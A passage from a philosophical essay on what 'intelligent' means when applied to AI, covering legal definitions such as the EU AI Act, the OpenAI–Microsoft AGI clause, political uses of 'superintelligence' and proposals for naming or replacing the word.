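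None of these experiments changed only the word "intelligent". Langer and colleagues compared whole names, which differ in other ways too, and Inie and Hou studied humanlike language in general. Myers and Everett's participants rated an AI as more moral after reading that it had become more intelligent, but this described a change in the machine, not just a new name for it. In a better test, researchers would show two groups the same table of scores, tell one group that the system was "the most intelligent yet", and ask both whether it should allocate hospital beds. To find out whether people defer to the system, the researchers would then have to let participants overrule it and count how often they did.

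### How laws define AI

Lawmakers can't wait for such experiments, because they have to say which machines a law covers. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has "artificial intelligence" in its full title, but its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), doesn't mention intelligence. It defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after people start using it, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings.

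The EU took most of this wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries that revised its definition in 2023. A January 2021 definition in American federal law (title 15 of the United States Code) closely follows an earlier OECD version.

| Feature | EU AI Act | OECD (2023) | United States Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose objectives? | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Defined by humans |
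| What does the system do? | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Perceives environments, turns what it perceives into models, and uses them to formulate options |
| Which outputs? | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varies between systems | Not mentioned |
| Adapting after release | Possible but not required | Varies between systems | Not mentioned |

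All three definitions describe what a system does, and none requires it to understand anything or to have good objectives. They are therefore close to the performance sense of intelligence, except that a system doesn't have to perform well. A spam filter that learned from examples counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act even if it works very badly. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a simple thermostat doesn't count.

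The differences between the definitions could matter for a machine that had acquired an objective nobody gave it. The European definition would cover that machine, since it allows objectives to be implicit. The American definition, read literally, might not, although people worry about this kind of machine most.

Hard cases remain without the word "intelligence". Lawyers now argue about "infers" instead, and in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which systems count. But this argument is narrower, because a company that wants to know whether the Act covers its software can look at how the software produces its outputs without needing a theory of the mind. The Act also bases many of its duties on use, so software that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than software that recommends songs. For general-purpose models, it presumes that a model has "high-impact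 capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Other legislators have kept the association between intelligence and human thought. A 2018 American defence law defined AI partly as a system "designed to think or act like a human", and the same definition mentioned "an intelligent software agent". Anyone applying those words literally would have to decide what thinking like a human involves.

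### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft made the scope of a commercial licence depend on an undefined idea of intelligence. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep a very important technology out of the hands of one commercial partner.

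OpenAI's charter described AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but nobody had settled how to measure that. This hardly mattered in 2019. Microsoft could sign because AGI seemed far away, and OpenAI could sign because the exclusion protected its mission. Parties to a contract often choose a vague word when agreeing on a precise one doesn't seem worth the time. Courts routinely interpret "reasonable" and "best efforts" with the help of generations of earlier cases, but there were none about AGI.

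The vagueness became expensive as the models improved and earned more. Suppose a start-up pays its backer a fifth of its revenue until it achieves AGI, and has revenue of $50 billion a year. Each year that AGI goes unrecognized is worth $10 billion to the backer. The two companies might agree about every score the system has achieved and still have a financial reason to disagree about whether to call it AGI.

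In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later fell out with it, filed a lawsuit asking a court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and so lay outside Microsoft's licence. He later withdrew the suit. Hendrycks and colleagues have since scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent.

OpenAI and Microsoft have tried more than one working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, but it measures the ability to make money. A system of limited intelligence might pass by placing advertisements slightly better than its rivals, and a system that cured most diseases would fail if its makers had to give the cures away.

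In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Less now depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first.

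A panel removes the unfairness of letting one party decide when its own obligations end, but the experts would still have had to choose a definition themselves. They would also have had to decide what counts as the system, and billions of dollars could have depended on that decision. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the game-like test ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

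No panel had to make that choice, because the companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026, after seven years. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but loses exclusivity, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Neither date depends on what the technology can do. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI.

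The word "AGI" kept some legal importance in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial the day after the companies announced the new terms. Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* describes the company's interpretation of AGI as central to his allegations. But people at OpenAI could now use the word more freely. Under the 2025 terms, formally declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI would have started an expensive dispute with Microsoft. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that he gave no definition or test.

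### "Superintelligence" in politics

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

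The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Defining intelligence by performance suits the statement's purpose, since the signatories fear what such a system could do whether or not it understands anything. A workable law would have to specify how large a margin is significant and which tasks count. It would also have to apply before the system was built, when there would be nothing to test.

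Less than a year later, the American government gave the word a far wider meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the whole order, which applies the new term to exactly the technologies that the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. Even a government office's spam filter therefore became Super Intelligence, though it worked no better than before. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems.

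MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of people wanted stricter safeguards. The experiments on wording give little reason to expect the change to work. Langer and colleagues didn't test "super intelligence", but their participants thought AI more capable than an algorithm and trusted it less, so a grander name might raise expectations without increasing trust.

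The order's new meaning of "Super Intelligence" could confuse the debate about banning superintelligence. Suppose a senator proposes a ban, and an official replies that the government has used Super Intelligence for years to answer questions about passports without harming anyone. The reply would be true in the order's sense of the term but irrelevant to the proposal, and a listener who didn't know about the order might think the official had answered the senator.

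On the day of the order, Trump and six technology companies also signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its commitments: internal controls on models, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee at each company to review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Little in it depends on what "Super Intelligence" means, because the companies are named and their duties are fairly concrete. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

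Other countries haven't all adopted the new name. A Brazilian report of the December meeting, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, explained that "SI" is the term Trump uses for AI. Two governments could hold regular talks even if one called them a dialogue on superintelligence and the other called them a dialogue on AI. A treaty limiting "superintelligence" would cause more trouble if one side took the word to mean all AI and the other took it to mean a machine that nobody had yet built.

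OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits of this kind for companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want AI companies to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Control would then depend on a measure of intelligence again, as it did under the AGI clause. Companies that now advertise their highest scores would have a reason to favour whichever test made their own model look least intelligent. Companies would probably agree more easily on limits for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, because an inspector could test for those abilities without deciding how smart the model was.

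## Can one word serve both senses?

An inspector can test a model's ability to break into computers without deciding whether the model is intelligent, but most people will go on asking how intelligent machines are. Some writers think "intelligent" means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Others think it has two related meanings, as "healthy" does in "healthy body" and "healthy breakfast". A third group wants to stop using the word for machines, and a fourth would keep it but specify the sense each time.

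A good proposal has to make it harder to infer understanding, good goals, moral status or authority from a test score alone, while still letting engineers compare systems. People outside philosophy also have to be willing to adopt it, or it won't help those who read the news.

### What is left when nobody may say "intelligent"

The philosopher William James once found his friends on a camping trip arguing about a squirrel. It was clinging to a tree, and when a man walked round the tree to see it, the squirrel moved round too and kept the trunk between them. The friends couldn't agree whether the man went round the squirrel. James said that he did if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once James had separated these two meanings, his friends had nothing left to argue about.

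In his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to detect arguments that are only about a word. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that captures part of their original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. If they can, they should argue about that sentence instead.

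Suppose an engineer tells her uncle that her company's latest model is intelligent. Her uncle, a Thomist (a follower of Aquinas), says it isn't. They agree not to say "intelligent", "smart" or "clever" for the rest of the evening.

| Question | Engineer | Her uncle | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model get 98 out of 100 on an unpublished physics exam? | Yes | Yes | Marking the paper |
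| Does it grasp that its answers are true? | Yes | No | An account of what grasping a truth takes, and evidence about the model |
| Would deleting it wrong the model? | No | No | An account of moral status, and evidence of whether the model feels or wants anything |

They agree about the score, so they can't have been arguing about that. They do disagree about whether the model grasps truth, but "grasp" is hardly clearer than "intelligent", so they ban that word too. Instead, they ask whether the model detects when two of its answers conflict, and whether it withdraws an answer when somebody shows it an experiment that refutes it. They can test for both, and they get the same results.

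Her uncle still thinks that seeing why a conclusion must be true is something more than doing all this. The engineer thinks it involves nothing more than being organized to do all this reliably. Chalmers allows for disagreements like this, which remain when people have no simpler words left to state them in. So their argument was about minds. Another engineer might have meant only that the model got 98 marks, and might have no opinion about truth. Her dispute with the uncle would then have been merely verbal, like the one about the squirrel.

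What the engineer and her uncle owe the model is another separate question. Both think deleting it would be harmless, but her reason is that it feels nothing, while his is that there is nobody there who could be wronged. Neither thinks that failing the exam would weaken a baby's claim on us.

People can use Chalmers's method to find out what they disagree about, but not to decide which word to use afterwards. The choice of word can matter even when the dispute is verbal. Two officials may agree about exactly what happened to a prisoner, and a great deal may still depend on whether they call it torture.

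### One meaning for people and machines

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment at length. Chen and his colleagues start from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, even if it multiplies very well.

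Chen and his colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is roughly the ability to pass Turing's test. Another group at the university found in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The next tier requires expert work in several fields, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen's group thinks the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any humans reach the last.

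The main argument for a single meaning is that it treats people and machines alike, as Turing did. Nobody looks inside a new colleague's head to check that she understands the work, and the *Nature* comment argues that we should not demand more of machines. On this view, models can be intelligent even though they state falsehoods with confidence, since people have false memories. Nor does it matter that models need far more examples than a child does, since a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who reached the same level in a year.

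The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2026) starts from two concepts of intelligence, one judged by outcomes and the other by understanding, and sides with outcomes in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, a post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He argues that denying that a machine is intelligent because it doesn't work as we do is like denying that an Airbus flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He thinks AI now gives so many signs of intelligence that the people who deny it must prove their case, by devising an experiment in which humans succeed and machines fail.

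The comparison with flying is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence needs a brain like ours. But we can see that an Airbus is flying, whereas the engineer and her uncle have seen everything the model did and still disagree. Meyer's experiment would compare more outcomes, so it could refute a critic who says a machine without understanding must fail somewhere. It wouldn't persuade the uncle, who expects the model to do well, though Meyer could fairly ask him what evidence would change his mind.

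One of Meyer's examples also weakens his argument. Any current system can translate a foreign sentence as "he sees her" and not "him sees she", and can explain the grammar when asked. Meyer adds that English children get this right without ever having heard of the accusative case, and that nobody thinks them stupid. This shows that people can produce correct sentences without understanding the rule, so correct sentences alone don't show that a machine understands it, though its explanation of the grammar is better evidence.

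In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the *Nature* comment. He says a quick look in a grocer's shop is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make things that look like fruit. He thinks the same is true of sentences from a machine that engineers built to produce the sort of thing people say.

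Chen and his colleagues could reply that a thorough enough test would distinguish real intelligence from an imitation, and that models have been tested much more than briefly. This seems right about the tests, but they would have to give up the idea that we should judge machines exactly as we judge a new colleague.

Other critics think the comment changes the meaning of its terms partway through, the fault that Müller and Cannon found in the argument about AI's dangers. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Daniel Story says on Daily Nous that the comment first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it a bias to expect a machine to move about, although humans can. Elisa Freschi objects to the comparison of hallucinations with false memories. She thinks a model's errors are wrong statistical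 matches rather than hallucinations, which is why they can be so unlike ours.

None of this shows that the models lack general intelligence, but it suggests that even people who are trying to use the word in one sense find it difficult. The comment's ending has the same problem. It compares the arrival of these machines with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and says that our place in the world won't be the same. The reason for that change would be obvious if "intelligence" also meant whatever makes people special, but it isn't obvious if general intelligence is only the ability to do most cognitive tasks.

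A single meaning suits engineers, and many people already talk as if there were one, but it does little to block the faulty inferences. Chen and his colleagues do block one by saying that an oracle could be intelligent without having any goals, so a reader can't infer good goals from intelligence. But they infer understanding from performance, and anyone who adopts their usage accepts that inference whenever they call a machine intelligent. The inference may be sound, but it should be a conclusion that people can question.

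### Healthy bodies and healthy food

"Animal" has the same meaning whether we are talking about a dog or a hen, while the two meanings of "bank" are unrelated. Aquinas thought some words fell between these cases, and his example, taken from Aristotle, was "healthy". A body is healthy when it works as it should. We call medicine and food healthy because they help make a body healthy, and urine healthy because it is a sign that the body is. Aquinas called this *analogical* use, in which a word has several meanings that all relate to one main case.

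Analogical words rarely mislead people who know how the meanings are related. Nobody hears that broccoli is healthier than chocolate and concludes that the broccoli feels better. If everyone understood "intelligent" in this way, a machine could be more intelligent than a person without anyone thinking that it deserved a vote. This is the best thing about the proposal. To use it, though, we have to say how a machine's intelligence is related to ours, and there are several possibilities:

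- **A sign.** A model's answer might be intelligent as a letter is, because it shows the intelligence of whoever is behind it. But a chess engine finds moves that its programmers would never have thought of, so its play is a poor sign of how well they play.
- **A cause.** A machine might be intelligent because it makes us more intelligent, as food makes us healthier. Engineers clearly don't mean this. A program that did pupils' homework perfectly and left them unable to do it themselves would count as stupid.
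- **A product.** The Vatican, which thinks the word misleads when people use it of AI, prefers to call AI a product of human intelligence. So is a kettle, and nobody calls kettles intelligent.
- **A similar role.** Aquinas said that we speak of "seeing" with the mind as well as with the eye because the mind does for what we understand what the eye does for what is visible. A machine's calculations might do for its task what a person's thinking does for hers.

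The last of these fits best. Tobias Müller, whose account Žalec adopts, attributes intelligence to computers by analogy, to the extent that they can do calculations relevant to part of a human problem. For example, a widow may want to know whether she can afford to stay in her house. A program can work out her tax and likely heating bills very well, but staying in the house isn't its problem. Žalec adds that AI depends permanently on human minds, since a tool does its job only when somebody uses it, while people were intelligent long before computers existed.

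Thomas Fuchs, Žalec's opponent, says that even "learning" is a metaphor when applied to machines, because learning requires lived experience and machines only adapt. Aquinas distinguished metaphor from analogy. When a poet says that a meadow smiles, the meadow does nothing that smiling does for a person. A program that works out a widow's tax, however, does part of what her own thinking would have done, so "intelligence" seems to be more than a metaphor here.

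Supporters of a single meaning could object that this makes human beings the standard for everything else. Aquinas could reply that we learn words like "wise" from people even though they apply most fully to God, so the case we learn a word from needn't be its best example. A Thomist could therefore use "intelligence" analogically and still leave open what a future machine might be. He would need evidence that the machine grasped truth, which the analogy wouldn't provide.

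Analogy explains well why engineers and philosophers came to share a word, and it requires engineers to give up nothing. It is a weak rule for public use, though. Most people know why food is called healthy, but hardly anyone could say which relation justifies calling a program intelligent, and a newspaper can't explain it each time. Readers who don't know the relation will probably take the word in the sense that applies to people.

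### Withdrawing the word from machines

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models process the form of a text, not its meaning, and aren't intelligent at all. He considers them new because they act successfully anyway, and he sums up the change by saying that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". Unlike a wave that knocks down a wall, a language model can learn from its results to do better. In the past, only living things could do that, or the gods and spirits that people believed in.

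His proposal makes it hard to state the argument for machine rule, which requires machines to be intelligent so that they can guide the less intelligent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a later lecture by Floridi, says that the change also matters for design and regulation. In his view, we would do better to ask what kind of agency these systems have than to debate whether they really think. That question is useful for drafting safety rules because a machine can do harm without thinking.

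Floridi's evidence is dated. In January 2023 ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He admitted even then that such errors tend to disappear, and models now solve much harder puzzles. If the old mistakes were evidence that the models understood nothing, the later successes should count as evidence against that conclusion. If Floridi replies that statistical processing can never amount to understanding, however good the answers are, then the mistakes were never his reason, and he needs an argument that would persuade the engineer as well as her uncle.

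"Agency" also has different meanings in computing and philosophy. Facal (2026) describes a tension between them in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a Canadian conference. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has experiences or moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that in much of the literature, writers including Floridi assume that artificial systems can act but don't ask how that is possible.

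So the new word, "agent", also leads to a faulty argument. Suppose an insurance company's software agent cancels a woman's policy by mistake, and her house burns down the next week. The company tells her to blame the software, because the software was the agent and agents are responsible for what they do. Agents in the philosopher's sense may well be responsible for what they do, but the software is an agent only in the engineer's sense, so the company should pay her.

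Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, suggest "artificial achievement" instead. They define human intelligence as a person's greatest capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that an artificial system uses algorithms. The goal has to be new because otherwise a test may measure practice. In their terms, the American bar exam is a test of achievement, since candidates spend months preparing for it.

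Practice can raise a person's score on a memory test without improving their memory in general. The average adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students practised for around 250 hours and reached 68 and 82, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. But other research found that people who train on digits get no better at remembering letters. Somebody who saw only the student's 106 digits would mistake his skill with digits for an exceptional memory. Gignac and Szodorai point out that AI systems often train on the content of the tests they later take, so their scores may also reflect a narrow skill.

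Unlike Floridi, they don't rule out intelligent machines. They concluded only that what they had seen by early 2024 was better evidence of achievement than of intelligence. Later scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by practice on the same questions, so their own definition might now allow them to say "artificial intelligence". This approach treats the evidence sensibly, but it only addresses which performances should count. It doesn't separate performance from understanding or from good judgement about ends, so a program that invented new frauds every day would pass their test for intelligence.

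Meyer also reports that the physicist Roger Penrose would call the technology "artificial cleverness" because it imitates the results of intelligence without the insight behind them. Aristotle's clever man, by contrast, may understand perfectly well what he is doing but lack good ends. Anyone who adopted Penrose's phrase would still have to say which sense of cleverness they meant.

### Would a new word stay neutral?

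In 1910 the American psychologist Henry Goddard coined "moron" as a neutral term for adults whose intelligence test scores were like those of children between about eight and twelve. Within a few decades people were using it as an insult. It acquired the contempt attached to earlier terms because people applied it to the same group for the same purposes.

A replacement for "intelligence" could also take on both senses. If people use "capability" to decide which machine to trust, they will soon hear "more capable" as praise for the machine's judgement. "The more capable should be in charge" already sounds almost as reasonable as "the more intelligent should be in charge".

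Words can also lose their associations. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and observatories employed many of them. The word no longer suggests a person, so the objection isn't decisive. But "computer" lost its human meaning after people stopped doing the job, whereas people are still intelligent and will go on needing the word "intelligent" to describe each other.

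The word is also very unlikely to be withdrawn. University departments and laws have "artificial intelligence" in their names, and the American government has ordered its agencies to write "Super Intelligence". Experiments on wording also give little reason to think another name would make people much less deferential. Engineers could manage without the word, though. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes in the Daily Nous discussion that Turing's 1950 paper uses "intelligence" only once after its title.

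### Saying which sense you mean

The simplest way to show which sense is meant is to number the senses. Philosophers sometimes write "intelligence₁" for performance and "intelligence₂" for the richer sense, and Chalmers recommends something like this when both sides want to keep a word. Subscripts work in a seminar, but ministers won't use them at press conferences.

Adding an adjective to "intelligence" is easier to say. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* distinguishes "familiar intelligence" from "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some things with subhuman ability at others. This distinction would help the council that bought Alder see that a model can be excellent in English and useless in Bengali. But it wouldn't help anyone see that a high score doesn't give a machine the right to decide, because "strange" describes what a machine is good at,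 not which sense of "intelligence" is meant.

People have used the adjective "artificial" with "intelligence" since 1955, but it doesn't show which sense of "intelligence" they mean, because it can be understood in two ways. The philosopher Robert Sokolowski pointed out in 1988 that artificial light is real light that people have made, while artificial flowers aren't flowers. The engineer takes artificial intelligence to be like the light, and her uncle takes it to be like the flowers. President Trump seems to have understood it in the second way when he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

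Engineers could use a term with a precise definition. In a 2008 blog post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed to measure *optimization power* by how small a target a system hits. To find it, we count all the possible outcomes, and divide by the number that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, judged by the system's own preferences. The answer in bits is the number of times we would have to double 1 to reach that figure, or

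optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a school has 1,024 possible timetables, and its program ranks them from the fewest free periods for children to the most. If the program finds the best one, it has 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If it finds the 32nd best, it has 5 bits, because 1,024 ÷ 32 = 32, which is 2⁵. A program that ranks the timetables in the opposite order, and finds the one the school ranks last, also has 10 bits.

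That last result is an advantage here, since nobody who knows it will think a high number means good goals. The term also doesn't suggest understanding, since Yudkowsky applies it to natural selection, which has no mind. But the number depends on which outcomes someone decided to count. If the school added another 1,024 timetables, all absurd ones with lessons at midnight, both programs' original scores would need recalculating, and the school's program would gain one bit without getting any better. For most real tasks, such as comforting a widower, nobody can count the outcomes.

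Technical terms can also mislead readers who never see their definitions, as Frasca-Spada illustrates with the word "belief". Some researchers define a belief as a model of the environment, and McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs, though he advised attributing mental qualities to machines one at a time instead of bundling them into a mind. An engineer could keep "intelligence" out of her report and still say that the system "believes" the patient has pneumonia, and a hospital manager who doesn't know the technical definition might then treat its output like a doctor's opinion.

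The best marker is a plain statement of the task, the score, and, if possible, how people did on the same task. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon already come close to this. Such a statement gives engineers everything they need to compare systems. It also prevents the faulty inferences better than the other proposals do, because anyone who infers understanding or authority from the score has to state the premise that connects them. People can still call a model intelligent in casual conversation, as long as they don't rely on the word when writing a contract or deciding who runs a hospital.

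This lets everyone in the dispute about minds keep their position. Chen and his colleagues can still say that a system which does nearly everything a person's mind can do must understand what it is doing. Floridi can still deny it, and a Thomist can still call the machine intelligent by analogy, if he says what the analogy is. But they would all have to defend claims that a shared word now lets them leave unstated.

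Accurate descriptions are long and dull. The engineer might write that her model answered 98 of 100 unpublished physics questions correctly, but her company would probably advertise it as smarter than a physics graduate. No rule about words is likely to prevent that. But a school considering replacing its physics teacher with the model could ask the company to restate the claim without the word "smarter". The school would then learn about the 98 questions, and could ask whether the model had ever taught anyone physics.
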